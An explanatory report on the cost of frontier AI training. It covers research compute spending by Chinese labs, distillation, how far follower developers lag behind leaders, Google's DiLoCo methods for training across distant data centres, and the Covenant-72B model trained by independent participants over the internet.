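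### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research

DeepSeek's report on V3 does not give the cost of its research, but two of its Chinese competitors disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimated what share of this spending went into the final training runs of released models. The last column of the table applies each company's share to V3's $5.576 million.

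| Company | Research compute in one year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | Research compute behind V3, at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $25 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $45 million |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million | $58 million |

The range of $25 million to $58 million for DeepSeek is only an illustration. Nobody outside the company knows its true share, and the percentages cover all the models a company released in about a year, whereas V3 was one model. But even the top of the range is little more than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

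To calculate the shares, Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for compute months before a release. They took the number of operations for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the cost formula. Utilisation and chip prices are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Within each repetition, they used the same utilisation and price for every model, reasoning that market conditions affect all models alike.

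The results have wide error bars. Training Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video models, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. The $216 million in Z.ai's filing covers payments to outside computing services but leaves out the hardware Z.ai owns.

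Three companies are a small sample, but they suggest that OpenAI is not unusual in spending most of its research compute on work other than final runs. A research compute budget of well over $100 million a year is a better guide to the cost of joining the followers than the price of V3's final run. A large company or a government could easily afford that, but most universities could not.

### How followers save

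The simplest way to save is to use published methods. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, a procedure for turning measured errors into changes to the model. Outside researchers had already described Muon. DeepSeek has also published its own methods for balancing experts and for 8-bit training, so later developers can use them without repeating the experiments behind them.

Followers also know which goals are reachable. Once a leading developer releases a model with a new ability, followers can concentrate on reproducing it, helped by rumours and by studying how the model behaves.

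A follower can go further and train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. It sends the leading model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader may have spent a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning to discover what a good answer looks like, but the follower only has to pay for using the product to get those answers.

Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would contain 26 billion tokens and cost about $650,000 at $25 per million tokens, the price that Fortune (2026) gave for Anthropic's model in April. Those tokens would amount to less than 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. Distillation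 on this scale cannot replace pre-training, but it could replace some of the costly trial and error that follows.

It is unclear how much the other followers rely on this. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. Many suspect that DeepSeek distils GPT or Claude. The Decoder found nothing in the company's V4 report to confirm this, and had not expected to. Followers' outputs can also be used to train other developers' models, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give the example of Nvidia's Nemotron, which was trained on outputs from DeepSeek.

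Distillation leaves a follower dependent on the leader. The follower can't copy an ability that no leader has yet shown, and a leader can cut off accounts that seem to be collecting answers for this purpose. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and listed a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips among the pressures on them.

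### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

It is tempting to conclude that falling costs will end the concentration of AI development. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. They describe the performance a developer can buy as

**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

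An improvement in either function lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest budgets (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already made this distinction for methods that let a model learn from less data.

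Suppose a leading developer can spend $1 billion on a training run, a follower can spend $20 million, and a new method halves the cost of reaching any level of performance. The follower can then train a model that would have cost $40 million before, and the leader can train one that would have cost $2 billion. More developers can afford to train models that the leader could train some time ago, but the leader still has fifty times as much compute as the follower.

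V4-Pro illustrates the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at a reported cost of up to $100 million. V4-Pro's pre-training used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and cost perhaps $16 million, and the finished model reasons better than GPT-5.2 in DeepSeek's tests. The performance effect is harder to observe because the leading developers no longer publish their methods, but OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same ideas with far more chips.

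Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. They point out that none of these assumptions is true. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret, both of which increase their advantage. A follower can reduce that advantage by learning from a leader's outputs, stealing its model or downloading one that another company has released.

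The gap can also close if better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader there gains almost nothing from more compute while everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. General-purpose models show little sign of one, given how much customers still pay for the best.

### How far behind the followers are

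Most estimates of the present gap are in months. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that the model's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at 3 to 12 months. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) published a translation of the report. Ahmed's estimate of "up to nine months" is within the same range.

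Other estimates compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% between American and Chinese models in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, put the gap at around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A narrower gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models are catching up faster. As models approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores has to shrink, even if the follower still needs as many months as before to match the leader. Estimates in months are therefore more useful, and they show the leaders ahead, as Pilz and colleagues expected.

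Compute alone would suggest a lag of more than one year, the highest estimate. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also make training twice as efficient every nine months, the leaders' effective compute grows roughly thirteenfold a year. At that rate, they would have passed V4-Pro's level about a year and a half before reaching Grok 4's.

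This calculation is crude because it leaves out V4-Pro's post-training, which may have been large, and treats all progress as an increase in effective compute. Algorithms may also be improving faster than the nine-month figure implies. Still, the followers seem to benefit from something besides their own compute and general progress in methods, probably including what they learn from the leaders' outputs. If so, stricter limits on distillation would lengthen the followers' lag somewhat, though they would keep the savings from published research.

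The length of the lag limits how much warning a government can get by overseeing the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues want those developers to use the time to test for dangerous abilities, share what they find with the government and build defences with their stronger models. For instance, developers could use these models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

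A lead of a few months helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some relevant abilities have already spread. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of virology knowledge, against a human average of 22.6%, according to the think tank's report. The largest developers may never provide early warning of what specialised models can do, because such models can take little compute to train. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, needed only about 10^20 FLOP. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to act early in such fields. With a lag of a year at most, much of that work would have to begin before any leading developer reports a dangerous ability.

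## Google's DiLoCo: training across distant data centres

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets a developer split one training run among data centres thousands of kilometres apart, over connections far slower than those inside a cluster. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the method in 2023 and has since published two major extensions. A run using DiLoCo takes about as many operations as one without it, or more. DeepSeek, by contrast, reduced the number of operations its models needed but kept its chips in one place.

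### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with data parallelism, in which copies of the model process different text and combine their changes after every step. Each copy's changes come from a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to adjust that parameter to reduce the error. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient for the whole batch, so the result is the same as if one machine had done all the work. But the copies have to exchange one number for every parameter in the model at each step.

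In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over a consumer internet connection, which typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Its example is a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps. At each step, a site has to send one gradient and receive another, at 32 bits per parameter:

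**2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days**

Doing this 235,000 times would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had the replicas work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round goes like this:

1. Every site copies the current shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
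3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient. It sums up the effect of all H steps but is no longer than an ordinary gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, which is the outer step, and the next round begins.

With k sites, shared weights θ, and θᵢ for the weights at site i at the end of round t, the last three steps are

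**Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]**

**θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))**

OuterOpt is the rule for the outer step. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from the old weights, which leaves the average of the sites' weights. If one weight starts a round at 2.0 and two sites move it to 1.6 and 1.8, the differences are 0.4 and 0.2. Their average, Δ, is 0.3, so the new shared weight is 1.7.

Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly. They got the best results from Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total, v, of earlier pseudo-gradients and shrinks the old ones a little each round. In its usual form, the rule is

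**v(t) = μ × v(t−1) + Δ(t)**

**θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × [Δ(t) + μ × v(t)]**

With μ at 0.9 and η at 0.7, the first round in the example would take the weight from 2.0 to about 1.6, further than plain averaging would. The steps get longer if later rounds keep moving the weight in the same direction, and shorter if the direction keeps changing, because the old terms cancel out.

The inner steps use AdamW, a standard method for training language models, so each site can run its usual software and use ordinary data parallelism among its own chips.

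Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to training on one machine. The replicas drift apart over hundreds of steps of separate training, and averaging several good models isn't guaranteed to produce another good model. Douillard and colleagues therefore had to test by experiment whether it would.

### What the first experiments found

In their main test, Google's researchers trained a model with 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps, then continued for another 64,000 in several different ways. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

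| How training continued | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with batches eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same compute and in the same time, while exchanging updates 500 times less often. To finish in that time, data parallelism had to use a very large batch, which wastes some compute because beyond a certain size each extra piece of text adds little to the accuracy of the gradient. The result therefore doesn't show that exchanging updates less often improves training. The last row shows that, with more time, the same compute could have produced a better model than either method did.

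Douillard and colleagues also tried grouping the training text by similarity and giving each site a different group. The final model was about as good as with a random split. The number of steps between exchanges, H, mattered more. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps helped little, but perplexity was 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. The models were tiny even for 2023, and the largest had 400 million parameters.

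With H = 500, Epoch AI's example needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the time falls from 5,000 years to about ten. The sites can also round each number in an update from 32 bits to 4 before sending it, which cuts the time to a little over a year.

Rounding the updates makes the model somewhat worse. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) measured the effect on a model with 2 billion parameters. 4-bit updates raised the prediction error by only 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones. Scores on text tests barely changed, but the average on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4. 2-bit updates raised the error by 32%, which the team judged unacceptable. Others have compressed updates further by sending only the largest changes, as in Covenant-72B, a model that independent participants trained over the internet.

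A year of communication is still too long, since DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in about 54 days. But a site with the hardware to train V3 would not be on a home connection. DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, and V3's weights alone would fill the memory of 17 H100s at two bytes per parameter. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the speed of an enterprise connection as 10 gigabits per second. The table repeats the calculation at that speed.

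| Method | Exchanges | Total exchange time at 60 megabits per second | Total exchange time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 32 bits | 235,000 | 5,300 years | 32 years |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 32 bits | 470 | 11 years | 23 days |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 4 bits | 470 | 16 months | 3 days |

For anyone who can house a full copy of such a model, then, an ordinary business connection would probably be fast enough.

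### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. After the last inner step, every site has to send an update for the whole model at once, and its chips sit idle until the new weights arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this wait in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

They divided the parameters into fragments and gave each fragment its own place in the cycle. If fragment p has the offset t_p, the sites exchange it only at steps t where

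**t mod H = t_p**

which means that dividing the step number by H leaves a remainder of t_p. Every fragment still goes out once per cycle, but the fragments take turns. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and switch to the merged version a few steps after sending their own. By then the merged version is slightly out of date, but this does little harm if the delay is short.

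Google's later experiments used 24 fragments, a cycle of 24 steps and a delay of two steps. At every step, each site sends one fragment and receives another, so the connection carries about a twenty-fourth of the model per step. The cycle is much shorter than the original 500 steps, so this version sends more data in total, but it spreads the traffic evenly and the sites keep computing during the transfers.

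When communication and computation overlap completely, a run takes as long as the slower of the two, rather than the sum of both. In the example with H = 500 and 4-bit updates, a connection of about 540 megabits per second would be enough to finish the exchanges within V3's 54 days.

### The cost of adding replicas

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of replicas grows. Douillard and colleagues saw early signs of this in their 2023 experiments, which kept the number of steps per replica fixed, so each added replica increased the total compute. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one replica to 15.18 with four and 14.91 with 16, but it was 14.96 with 64, which used four times as much compute as 16. Some of this inefficiency comes from processing so much text per step, which would make data parallelism less efficient too.

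Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo. These are formulas, like the one Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary training, that predict how performance changes with scale. DiLoCo improved predictably as models grew, but Epoch AI reads the study as showing that a developer using eight replicas instead of one needs about 1.5 times as much compute to train an equally good model.

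For 10,000 replicas, Epoch AI's naive estimate is a factor of six. Both figures fit the rule

**extra compute factor ≈ k^0.195**

where k is the number of replicas. The rule gives 1.14 for two replicas and 1.8 for 23. It gets shakier the further it goes beyond eight, and the failure of 64 replicas to beat 16 suggests that the true penalty could rise faster. What counts is the number of copies that train separately, not the number of chips. A developer with five enormous data centres has only five replicas in this sense, however many chips each contains.

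The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the pseudo-gradients from different sites are almost at right angles to one another, so averaging them cancels much of their length. This helps to explain why many replicas are hard to combine. If M pseudo-gradients are equally long and exactly at right angles, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. With 16 sites, the shared model would move only a quarter as far as each site did.

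The team therefore averaged the lengths and the directions separately, then multiplied the two results, so that the outer step no longer shrank as they added sites. In an experiment with 16 sites, applying this to most of the model raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests. Better merging can evidently recover part of the penalty, so 1.5 is an estimate for one version of the method.

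### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both earlier versions still required the sites to keep pace with one another, so if one stalled, the others had to wait. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, which removes this requirement.

Each independent group of chips, called a learner, trains its own replica of the model at its own speed. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and performs the outer steps. Its workload is light, and it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. When a fragment is due to be synchronised, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back. It can proceed once a minimum number of learners are ready, and in most of the experiments that minimum was one.

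If the syncer always went ahead with the first learner to report, it would ignore most of the others' work. It therefore waits a little longer, for as long as the merged fragment can still arrive without delaying anyone. It also gives each learner's contribution a weight:

**weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)**

A learner's counts reset whenever it receives an updated fragment. A learner that has processed more text since then has more influence, especially if it took fewer, larger steps. A learner that misses a few rounds catches up from the fragments it receives. One that has been away for longer copies the current state from a healthy learner, which keeps training during the copy.

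Without the extra wait, the model did much worse on image tests. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two generations of Google's TPU chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model's average score on image tests was 37.6. When the syncer waited only for the first learner, the chips did useful work 100% of the time, but the score fell to 25.7. With the short extra wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

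Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, announced the main results, two of which come from simulations.

| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed needed with eight data centres | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Useful training with frequent hardware failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
| Average accuracy on text and image tests | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |

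The speeds in the first row are for a model with 5 billion parameters that takes one second per step and spends 95% of its time computing. The figure of 0.84 assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, still a sixtieth of what data parallelism needs. A larger model would need a faster connection. Longer steps would reduce the speed needed, and with five-second steps the speeds in the first row fall to 40 and 0.17 gigabits per second.

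The comparison in the second row makes Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage look larger than it is, because the 27% is for a system that stops completely at each failure. The team simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. Developers can also use elastic training, which drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. In the same simulation, elastic data parallelism achieved 58%.

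The failure rate in Google's simulation is also high compared with Meta's experience. Meta's Llama Team counted 466 interruptions on 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about one per chip every five years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 230,000 did in Google's simulation. At the nearest simulated sizes, 150,000 and 300,000 chips, elastic data parallelism reached 88% and 80%, against 98% and 96% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. The improvement is worthwhile but far smaller than the one in the announcement.

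Reducing wasted time can offset some of the replica penalty. Raising the share of time spent on useful training from 58% to 88% yields about 1.5 times as much useful training from the same chips, which would just cancel a penalty of 1.5. Raising it from 88% to 98% would yield only about a tenth more. DiLoCo can therefore lower the total cost of a run only if the cluster is enormous or the penalty is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate.

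The accuracy results suggest that the quality loss is small. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating failures among 1.2 million chips. The model scored 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism without failures. After models from both methods received the same brief post-training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model did better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and worse on a broad knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4), so neither method was clearly ahead.

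Similar scores do not rule out a replica penalty. If prediction error falls with compute to the power of −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a method that needs 1.5 times the compute to reach the same error would have an error only 2% higher when given the same compute. A difference that small is easy to miss in test scores that vary by a point or two from one run to the next. But making it up would take 50% more compute, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier run.

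Some evidence suggests that the gap closes with longer training. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens and got an average text score of 54.4 with Decoupled DiLoCo, against 55.1 with data parallelism. On 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead, at 64.9 against 64.5. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tried the method on a smaller scale with nanochat, an open-source kit for training a small chatbot on a budget of about $100. Their version of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism in pre-training, possibly because the training was short, and post-training didn't make up the difference.

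All these models are small by current standards. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3×10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's. Douillard describes Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches Google is exploring for future models, and says tightly synchronised training works very well for today's best ones.

### Training over real distances

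Google has also tested the method on chips that really were far apart. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in four regions of the United States (one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains). According to Douillard, the sites communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide.

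Training was about as fast as when all eight learners were in one data centre. The syncer took longer to exchange fragments over the slower connections, but each exchange still finished within a single training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

Douillard reports that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same distance. The team's paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run with data parallelism would arrange faster connections in advance. The comparison with a single data centre is more informative, because it shows that distance did not slow Decoupled DiLoCo down, at least for a model of this size.

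Other developers are trying much longer distances. In November 2026, the company Core Automation described a training run across sites about 9,000 miles apart. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so that distance adds about 72 milliseconds each way. The delay would be serious for chips that share a layer. It should hardly matter to replicas that exchange updates every few minutes, or in the background while they train, and the capacity of the connection limits them far more.

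### Who gains first

Training across distant data centres is most immediately useful to large companies that can't get enough electricity at a single site. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that shortages of power and cooling were pushing clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators beyond single data centres. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions.

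However, these companies may not need DiLoCo. In its study of AI's power problem, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that uses ordinary data parallelism, synchronising after every step. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre next to each one, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. The plants might not be available, but Epoch AI used them to show that enough power exists within a manageable distance.

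The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, which could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It then worked out whether the sites could synchronise fast enough:

- The largest batch that training could use efficiently is about 1.1 billion tokens, by extrapolation from smaller runs. That makes 1.8 million steps, so each step can take only about five seconds.
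- To add no more than 5% to the training time, each synchronisation has to finish within a quarter of a second.
- Signals need only 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network.
- Sending the gradients in the remaining time takes connections of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

Epoch AI estimated that this capacity would cost $410 million, of which $290 million was for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

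A rich company might prefer fibre because of the replica penalty. A penalty of 1.5 means that a third of the compute goes to making up for infrequent synchronisation, and a third of the servers would cost $50 billion. With 23 replicas, the penalty would probably be higher. At this scale, building the network and synchronising at every step would be much cheaper, provided that the company can get permission to lay the cables.

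There is some practical evidence that this works. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. With around 3,000 chips in total, training ran at over 96% of its speed in a single data centre. Google also used data parallelism to spread the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, though these were close together.

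DiLoCo is more attractive to a large company when fast connections aren't available, or when it wants to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested the second case with a 2-billion-parameter model. They started with four learners and added more at times, to imitate data centres with spare chips at night. With a peak of 16 learners, training finished in 62% of the original time. Data parallelism took 80% with the same extra chips. With only one extra learner, data parallelism took longer than with none, because adding and removing chips interrupted the run. The total number of operations was the same in every case, and somebody still had to own and power the spare chips.

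Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before spreading a run over several. A network of sites adds points of failure and engineering work, and each site has its own permits and regulations. A single campus is also a safer investment, because it can run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. Epoch AI thinks companies will prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and combinations of several sites beyond 10 gigawatts.

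Limits on the grid will lead AI developers to spread training across several sites. In the United States, requests to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and the country's highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites in several regions avoid some of these problems. A limit on power at any one site is therefore unlikely to stop frontier training runs from growing, and a government probably would not slow AI by refusing permission for the largest campuses.

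### What becomes harder to detect

A company that trains over dedicated fibre remains easy to find. Each site in Epoch AI's plan would draw hundreds of megawatts, and laying 4,800 kilometres of cable would require permits from many authorities. An inspector could also follow the cables to see which sites belonged together. A developer using DiLoCo can do without dedicated fibre, because the data could travel over ordinary connections between data centres.

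The sites can also be much smaller. Each copy of Llama 3.1-405B filled only eight racks. If Meta had put each of the 128 copies in a different building and used DiLoCo, the penalty would have been about 2.6, extrapolating from Epoch AI's estimate. The same 16,384 chips would then have needed about 200 days instead of 78 to train an equally good model. That is slow and expensive, but possible for a developer determined to avoid attention, and satellite images of large construction sites would not reveal it. Chip purchase records still could, because the developer would need just as many chips.

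## Covenant-72B: pre-training by independent participants over the internet

Covenant-72B is a language model that independent participants trained together over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission, whereas Google owned every chip in its DiLoCo experiments. The company Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in crypto tokens for work on AI.

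*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, more than any earlier pre-training run by independent participants over the internet. That is about a seventh of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

The run had at least 70 participants, judging by the IDs recorded on the blockchain. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum because an ID can change hands, but one owner could also hold several IDs, which would make the count too high. The organisers accepted at most 20 contributions per round, and the average was 16.9. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100.

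Two earlier internet runs had admitted only approved participants. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s. Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, used a method in which machines synchronise after every step but send very little data each time. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that in the latest version, a machine can send just the sign (plus or minus) and position of each selected value.

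### Sending one value in 64

Covenant AI's training method, SparseLoCo, is a version of DiLoCo with much smaller updates. As in DiLoCo, each participant trains alone, here for 30 inner steps, and calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δ. It then sends only the largest values and saves the rest for later. For participant r in round t, with R participants in all:

**Δᵣ(t) = θ(t) − θᵣ(t)**

**sᵣ(t) = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t)))**

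**eᵣ(t+1) = β × eᵣ(t) + Δᵣ(t) − sᵣ(t)**

**θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (1/R) × Σᵣ sᵣ(t)**

Here θ is the shared weights at the start of the round, θᵣ is the participant's own weights after its 30 steps, and s is what it sends. Top-k keeps the k values furthest from zero, and Q rounds them. The error feedback, e, stores everything the participant didn't send, which is multiplied by β (0.95) and added to the next round's pseudo-gradient. The last line is the outer step, whose size, α, was 1 for most of the run.

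Error feedback keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a weight should move by 0.3 every round, but 0.3 is always too small to be selected for sending. After the first round, the participant stores the 0.3. In the second round the candidate value is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3, or about 0.59. In the third it is about 0.86, and eventually it is large enough to send.

The method selects values separately within blocks of 4,096 weights, and keeps 64 from each block. It rounds each of them to 2 bits, which allows four different levels. The receiver also has to know where in the block each value belongs, and a position between 1 and 4,096 takes 12 bits. So for each block:

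**uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits**

**compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits**

**131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146**

Most of the data a participant sends therefore records the positions of the selected values. If the positions didn't have to be sent, sending one value in 64 at a sixteenth of the precision would compress the update 1,024 times. In theory, each position needs at least about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this minimum added too much overhead. The 146-fold compression is relative to 32-bit updates, and relative to the 4-bit updates that Google tested with DiLoCo it is about 18-fold.

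Discarding 98% of each update does surprisingly little harm. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. DiLoCo's outer step relies on momentum, a running total of earlier pseudo-gradients. In their tests on a model with 512 million parameters, removing momentum raised the prediction error from 2.76 to 2.87. Error feedback is also a running total, but of unsent changes, so it loses its largest entries each time they are sent. When the researchers gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the entries after every round, the error was still 2.76. SparseLoCo can do without the usual outer momentum because error feedback seems to do the same job.

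This also explains why the model gets much worse if a developer keeps DiLoCo's ordinary momentum and simply sends fewer values. The momentum probably keeps pushing along the few large values that got through. Sending a random 3% of values gave an error of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for the largest 3%. Rounding to 2 bits did not measurably increase the error, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model, with an error of 4.79.

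Sarfi and colleagues found that SparseLoCo can beat DiLoCo, though not at every setting. In their largest test, with 2 billion parameters and 16 participants, SparseLoCo's error was 2.36, against 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. If error falls with compute as Kaplan and colleagues found, closing the gap with ordinary training would take between 10 and 30% more compute. But participants in that test sent 6.25% of the values, four times the 1.56% that Covenant-72B's participants sent. At 1.56%, in the smaller model with 16 participants, SparseLoCo was barely better than DiLoCo with 15 steps between exchanges (2.76 against 2.77) and worse with 50 (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B used 30 steps. Its training may well have needed over 30% more compute than ordinary training, but nobody has measured the difference at full size, because that would mean paying for a second run.

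### Whether the link speeds add up

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, mostly communication, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's participants trained for 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so their chips were training 82% of the time. That share was lower even though their model was a seventh of the size and they exchanged updates less than a third as often.

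Lidin and colleagues report these 70 seconds for 20 participants, with each "node" limited to receiving 500 megabits per second and sending 110. Many households can buy connections this fast, but these speeds are too slow to exchange the updates in 70 seconds. At 896 bits per 4,096 weights, an update for the whole model is 2.0 gigabytes, and each participant has to upload its own and download 19 others.

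| | Upload of 2.0 GB | Download of 38 GB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits apply to each participant | 145 seconds | 605 seconds | 12.5 minutes |
| Limits apply to each of eight chips | 18 seconds | 76 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Reported by Lidin and colleagues | | | 70 seconds |

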